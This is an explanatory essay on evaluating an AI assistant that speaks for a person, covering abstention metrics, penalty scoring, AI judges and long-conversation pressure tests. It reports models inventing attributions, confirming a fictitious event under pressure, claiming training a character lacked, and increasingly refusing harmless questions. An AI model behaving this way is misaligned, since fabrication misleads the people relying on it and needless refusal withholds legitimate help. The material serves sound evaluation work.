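Dana answers before seeing the assistant's reply because a fluent reply might persuade Dana to agree with it. The second round shows which of Dana's views are unsettled, so the assistant doesn't lose marks for failing to predict them. Readers judge what the emails alone support because Dana can't easily forget a phone call about June and would judge this poorly.

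The tester should add questions with false premises, such as "Now that Dana has agreed to June, which week is best?" Each needs a counterpart with a true premise, such as one about a deadline Dana did accept. Otherwise an assistant that disputed every premise would score well. A few questions should also ask for private information the emails contain, such as the reason for Dana's leave.

Finally, the tester should run every question again without the emails to see whether they change the answers. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories, then removed the character's personality and goals at 3,846 decision points. Without them, the models still chose something the character would accept about three times in four. The character description changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five. Yet when interviewed during the story, the characters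 gave answers about their knowledge, relationships and traits that closely matched the description.

The comparison covered only how forcefully the characters acted, so the proportions may not apply to opinions about deadlines. But it suggests that a delegate can describe Dana correctly and still mostly make the model's own choices. If the assistant gives the same answer with and without the emails, that answer is weak evidence that the assistant represents Dana. The most useful test questions are ones that Dana would answer differently from a typical project manager.

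### When the person is dead

A dead person's later writing can partly replace their judgment in a test. Zhang and colleagues stopped each story roughly 50% to 70% of the way through and kept the author's continuation as a reference. A tester could similarly give a memorial bot a woman's letters up to 2010 and hold back the later ones. If she first mentions a subject in 2012, the bot should either decline to state her view or label its answer as a guess, which the tester can check against the 2012 letter.

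This works only for subjects she eventually wrote about, and her letters may show what she wanted a particular reader to think. Relatives can judge other replies, but they should do so separately, and the tester should report their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. If neither the letters nor the relatives can provide an answer, the tester can count how often the bot invents one but can't check whether its guesses are accurate.

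Someone who plans to leave a bot behind could make the test much stronger by answering a set of questions in advance and keeping the answers out of the bot's record.

### The measures

Suppose Dana's test has 120 answerable and 80 unanswerable questions. System A answers all 200, getting 150 right and 50 wrong. System B gets 92 right and 6 wrong, and declines the other 102.

To calculate every measure, we also need to know how those answers split between answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose A answered 112 answerable questions correctly and guessed 38 unanswerable ones correctly. B answered 94 answerable questions, 90 of them correctly, and four unanswerable ones, two of them correctly. Neither A nor B labelled any of these answers as a guess.

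| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 75% | 46% | 0% |
| Invention rate | Unanswerable questions given a flat answer ÷ unanswerable questions | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Over-refusal | Answerable questions declined ÷ answerable questions | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 49% | 0% |
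| Error among answers given | Wrong answers ÷ answers | 25% | 6% | No answers |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | Right answers − 3 × wrong answers | 0 | 74 | 0 |

Accuracy favours A, although A invented an answer every time the record lacked one. With three points off for each error, A scores 150 − 3 × 50 = 0 and B scores 92 − 3 × 6 = 74. Kalai and colleagues give a formula for choosing the penalty:

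penalty = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the confidence above which an answer is worth giving. A penalty of 3 sets *t* at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. With a penalty of 9, A would score −300 and B would score 38.

The penalty score needs to appear alongside over-refusal, because a system that always declines scores 0 whatever the penalty, which ties with A in the table. B declined 26 questions that Dana's emails answered, and the penalty score alone wouldn't show that. Higher coverage isn't always better, since a perfect system would answer only the 120 answerable questions, for a coverage of 60%.

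Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench uses two other measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a system declines, which is 95% for B. Precision is the share of declined questions that were unanswerable. B declined 102 questions, 76 of them unanswerable, so its precision is 75%.

### Supported answers and lucky guesses

Under the penalty score, A still gets credit for 38 correct guesses about things the record didn't contain. These are invented attributions, even though Dana would agree with them. If the tester counts every flat answer to an unanswerable question as an error, A has 112 right answers and 88 errors, and its score falls from 0 to −152, while B's falls only from 74 to 66.

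Lucky guesses can also occur on answerable questions. The assistant might assume that Dana prefers fixed prices because most project managers do, and be right without having found the email in which Dana says so. *Twin Worlds* (2026) points out that a model can give confident, consistent answers that come from its training instead of the evidence it was given. Asking the assistant the same question several times therefore won't reveal that it guessed.

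A tester can check whether an assistant relies on the record by changing a copy of it. For example, if the person accepted a May deadline in an email, the tester asks about the deadline, changes "May" to "July" and asks again, then deletes the email and asks a third time. An assistant that relies on the email should answer "May", then "July", and then say that it has no record.

### Calibration and stated stakes

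Labelled inferences need to be tested separately because they are neither flat answers nor refusals. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedges and questions back to the user. The tester can check whether each labelled guess had real grounds in the record, and compare the assistant's confidence with Dana's answers. If the assistant wrote "probably" 20 times and was right 14 times, those guesses were 70% accurate. With so few guesses, though, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Combining results from many volunteers gives a more precise average, but it can hide poor calibration for unusual people.

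Another test is to tell the system the stakes and see whether it adjusts. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models from late 2025 how much credit they would lose for errors or gain for abstaining. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

Small models may not respond to the stakes at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have risen. The wording affected abstention much more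 than the threshold did, so a developer who saw only the 91% could mistake the effect of the wording for good judgment.

Moon also tried applying a threshold, outside the model, to the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. This gave better control, but a threshold adjusted on one set of trivia questions worked poorly on another. A threshold that suits the volunteers' emails might therefore be wrong for Dana's.

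### The Situated Identity Test

The Situated Identity Test, which He and Yu released in September 2026, scores whether a system answers, abstains, rejects a premise or withholds when it should. Each question has hidden rules for which of these the reply must do and which claims it must include or avoid. Replying "I don't know which week" to the false-premise question about June would fail, because it doesn't dispute the supposed agreement.

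The test scores replies in two steps. One program identifies what a reply claims and does, and a second program compares the result with hidden rules. The first program doesn't see these rules, so it can't read the expected answer into a vague reply. A correct statement doesn't make up for a false one, so "Dana never agreed to June, but I remember the call where we settled it" would fail.

He and Yu have so far run only a pilot, with 22 questions about four invented people. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 varying amounts of information about each person. The people came in pairs with identical public profiles. Given only the profile, neither model ever produced an answer that fitted the intended person and ruled out the other. With access to the person's history, the models did so 88% to 100% of the time.

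The pilot can't show which model is better because most categories had only two questions, but its individual failures are more informative. Even with exactly the relevant evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed under pressure that its character had attended a symposium that never took place. Claude Opus 5 explained some biochemistry and claimed medical training that its character lacked.

The pilot also exposed faults in the scoring. An early version of the software treated keywords inside a denial as a claim, so "I never went to Paris" could count as a memory of Paris. Rescoring the same 384 replies after correcting this and other faults changed 69 verdicts. For the full test, He and Yu plan to use 10,000 questions about 50 invented people and have human reviewers check 1,000 replies, but they have not yet run the test or the human review.

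### Why asking the system isn't enough

A quicker test would be to ask the assistant what it doesn't know about Dana. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* that such answers can be misleading. They had models play survey respondents and told them that the respondent had never heard of a particular item, such as an obscure food supplement or company. Asked whether the respondent knew the item, two models said no in all 96 of their trials, which covered 24 real items.

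In a separate experiment, models played similar respondents under the same instruction and rated items from 1 to 7. Ratings have no correct answer, so the researchers paired each real item with an invented twin that had a similar-looking name. Psyllium husk, a real source of fibre, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". A model that had set its knowledge aside should have rated the two similarly, but real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on average. The difference appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41.

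For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero because two opposite results nearly cancelled out. Real household chemicals and food additives scored 0.36 points below their twins on questions about their known hazards, while real companies and civic organisations scored 0.44 points above theirs. Lee and colleagues made this split after seeing the average, so the finding needs confirmation, but it is a good reason to report results by type of question.

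The size of the leak is uncertain because the respondents were invented and no real people rated the items. Part of the gap may also come from how the words look, since someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer its name to "Psyllyer humb". Even so, a tester who had only asked the models whether they knew the items would have found no sign of a problem.

The same method would work for Dana's assistant. The tester could ask how Dana would rate a well-known supplier that the emails never mention, then ask about an invented supplier with a similar name. If the assistant consistently rates the real one higher, it is probably presenting the model's knowledge as Dana's opinion.

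### How far to trust an AI judge

Dana can't read thousands of replies, so a developer will want an AI model to judge most of them. This works well for short factual answers. Moon's AI judge agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of 240 replies, compared with 83.8% for a simple word-matching program. AI judges can also do well on role-play. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human judges, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

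Human and AI judges can agree much less on whether a character has shown knowledge it shouldn't have. In *LegalWorld* (2026), law students and an AI judge rated simulated legal cases. Their scores for how well the lawyers kept to their role were within one point 92.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the clients. The students tolerated clients who spoke with legal knowledge, while the AI judge treated this as a mistake. The AI judge may have been right to be stricter, but a developer needs to decide what counts as a mistake before using either set of scores.

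A judge can also be wrong about whose words it is reading. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to identify speakers from context in dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. People got 90.8% right, and the models did worse. In a test of a delegate, a judge that made this kind of error could credit Dana with something the supplier wrote.

Some LLM judges also mark down honest uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had Llama 3 compare the outputs of a stronger and a weaker GPT model. Llama 3 favoured the stronger model 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to that model's text. Newer judges may be less biased, but a developer should check, because a biased judge would penalise the assistant for labelling its guesses.

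Narrower questions help a judge model. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Qwen judge that gave one overall verdict scored 0.36 on the strictest measure of a hard test. Its score rose to about 0.62 when it judged task, stance or style separately. The developer could have the judge list each claim a reply makes about Dana and find the passage that supports it, instead of asking whether the reply represents her well.

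Even an accurate judge can distort a low invention rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of inventions (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of sound replies (its specificity). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the rate it will report:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

System B's true invention rate was 5%, so the judge would report 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 9.3%. That is nearly double the true rate, because sound replies are so common that the 5% the judge wrongly flags outnumber the inventions it catches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the calculation:

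corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 5%. To use this formula, the developer first has to measure the judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one sample to compare two systems can make the worse one look better if the judge makes different errors on each. For example, a judge that mistakes marked guesses for inventions will overcount inventions by a system that marks its guesses. The developer should therefore have people label a sample from each system.

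### Long conversations and persistent audiences

A delegate may handle a gap well in its first reply but not in its fiftieth. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and their measured personality moved towards the model's default. The loss was greater when users gave the models tasks than when they asked about the character. In conversations about the character, the models also refused harmless questions more often as the conversation went on.

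The AI judge in that study agreed only moderately with one of the researchers, with a kappa of 0.65 over 250 ratings. Zhang and colleagues found no such fading in their characters, whose interview scores typically stayed the same from start to finish. Their system gave each character a detailed profile and kept its goals and memories up to date, which may have helped.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues' method is practical to reuse. They generated each long conversation once, cut it at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. A tester could do this with a conversation about Dana's project and check whether the assistant still says at round 100 that it has no record of an agreement on June.

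The audience may also push for an answer. He and Yu plan five levels of pressure, which a supplier might apply like this:

1. The supplier assumes that Dana has agreed to June.
2. The supplier repeats it.
3. The supplier refers to an earlier chat in which the assistant supposedly confirmed it.
4. Someone with apparent authority "corrects" the assistant.
5. The supplier keeps insisting over several messages.

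The tester should then start a new conversation and ask whether Dana agreed to June. The assistant may remember that the supplier said so, but it mustn't have saved the claim as fact.

Some people will reword a question if the system doesn't answer it. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a research assistant that declines when its documents don't support an answer. One user systematically rephrased queries until it gave results. If a system has a 5% chance of inventing an answer on each attempt, ten independent attempts will produce at least one invented answer about 40% of the time. A test that asks each question once would miss this. Another user suggested replacing "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this". That may sound friendlier, but a supplier could think Dana's answer is on its way.

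### Checks after deployment

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Dana's suppliers will ask things no tester thought of, so the employer needs to keep checking the assistant after it starts answering real mail.

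The employer could draw a random sample of replies each week and have someone compare every claim about Dana with the record. Relying on Dana's complaints would miss plausible inventions that nobody noticed, and Dana might not correct the others, since few Habermolt users ever edited an opinion even with a weekly reminder. A small random sample could also miss inventions. If a reviewer finds none in 60 replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

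The reviewer should also check a sample of refusals for answers the assistant missed, and slip in a few test questions whose answers are known not to be in its records. The employer should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search tool. The questions also need updating, because "I have no record" becomes the wrong answer once Dana has replied about June.

Dana needs a way to check the system directly. Lin and colleagues say that any real use of AI YOU Town's digital twins would require consent, clear disclosure that the twin is an AI, and ways for users to inspect, correct and delete what the system has inferred about them. If Dana finds an invented preference in the assistant's memory, the employer can search past replies for it and tell everyone who received it. Until the employer finds the cause, it could limit the assistant to quoting Dana's emails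 and forwarding questions.
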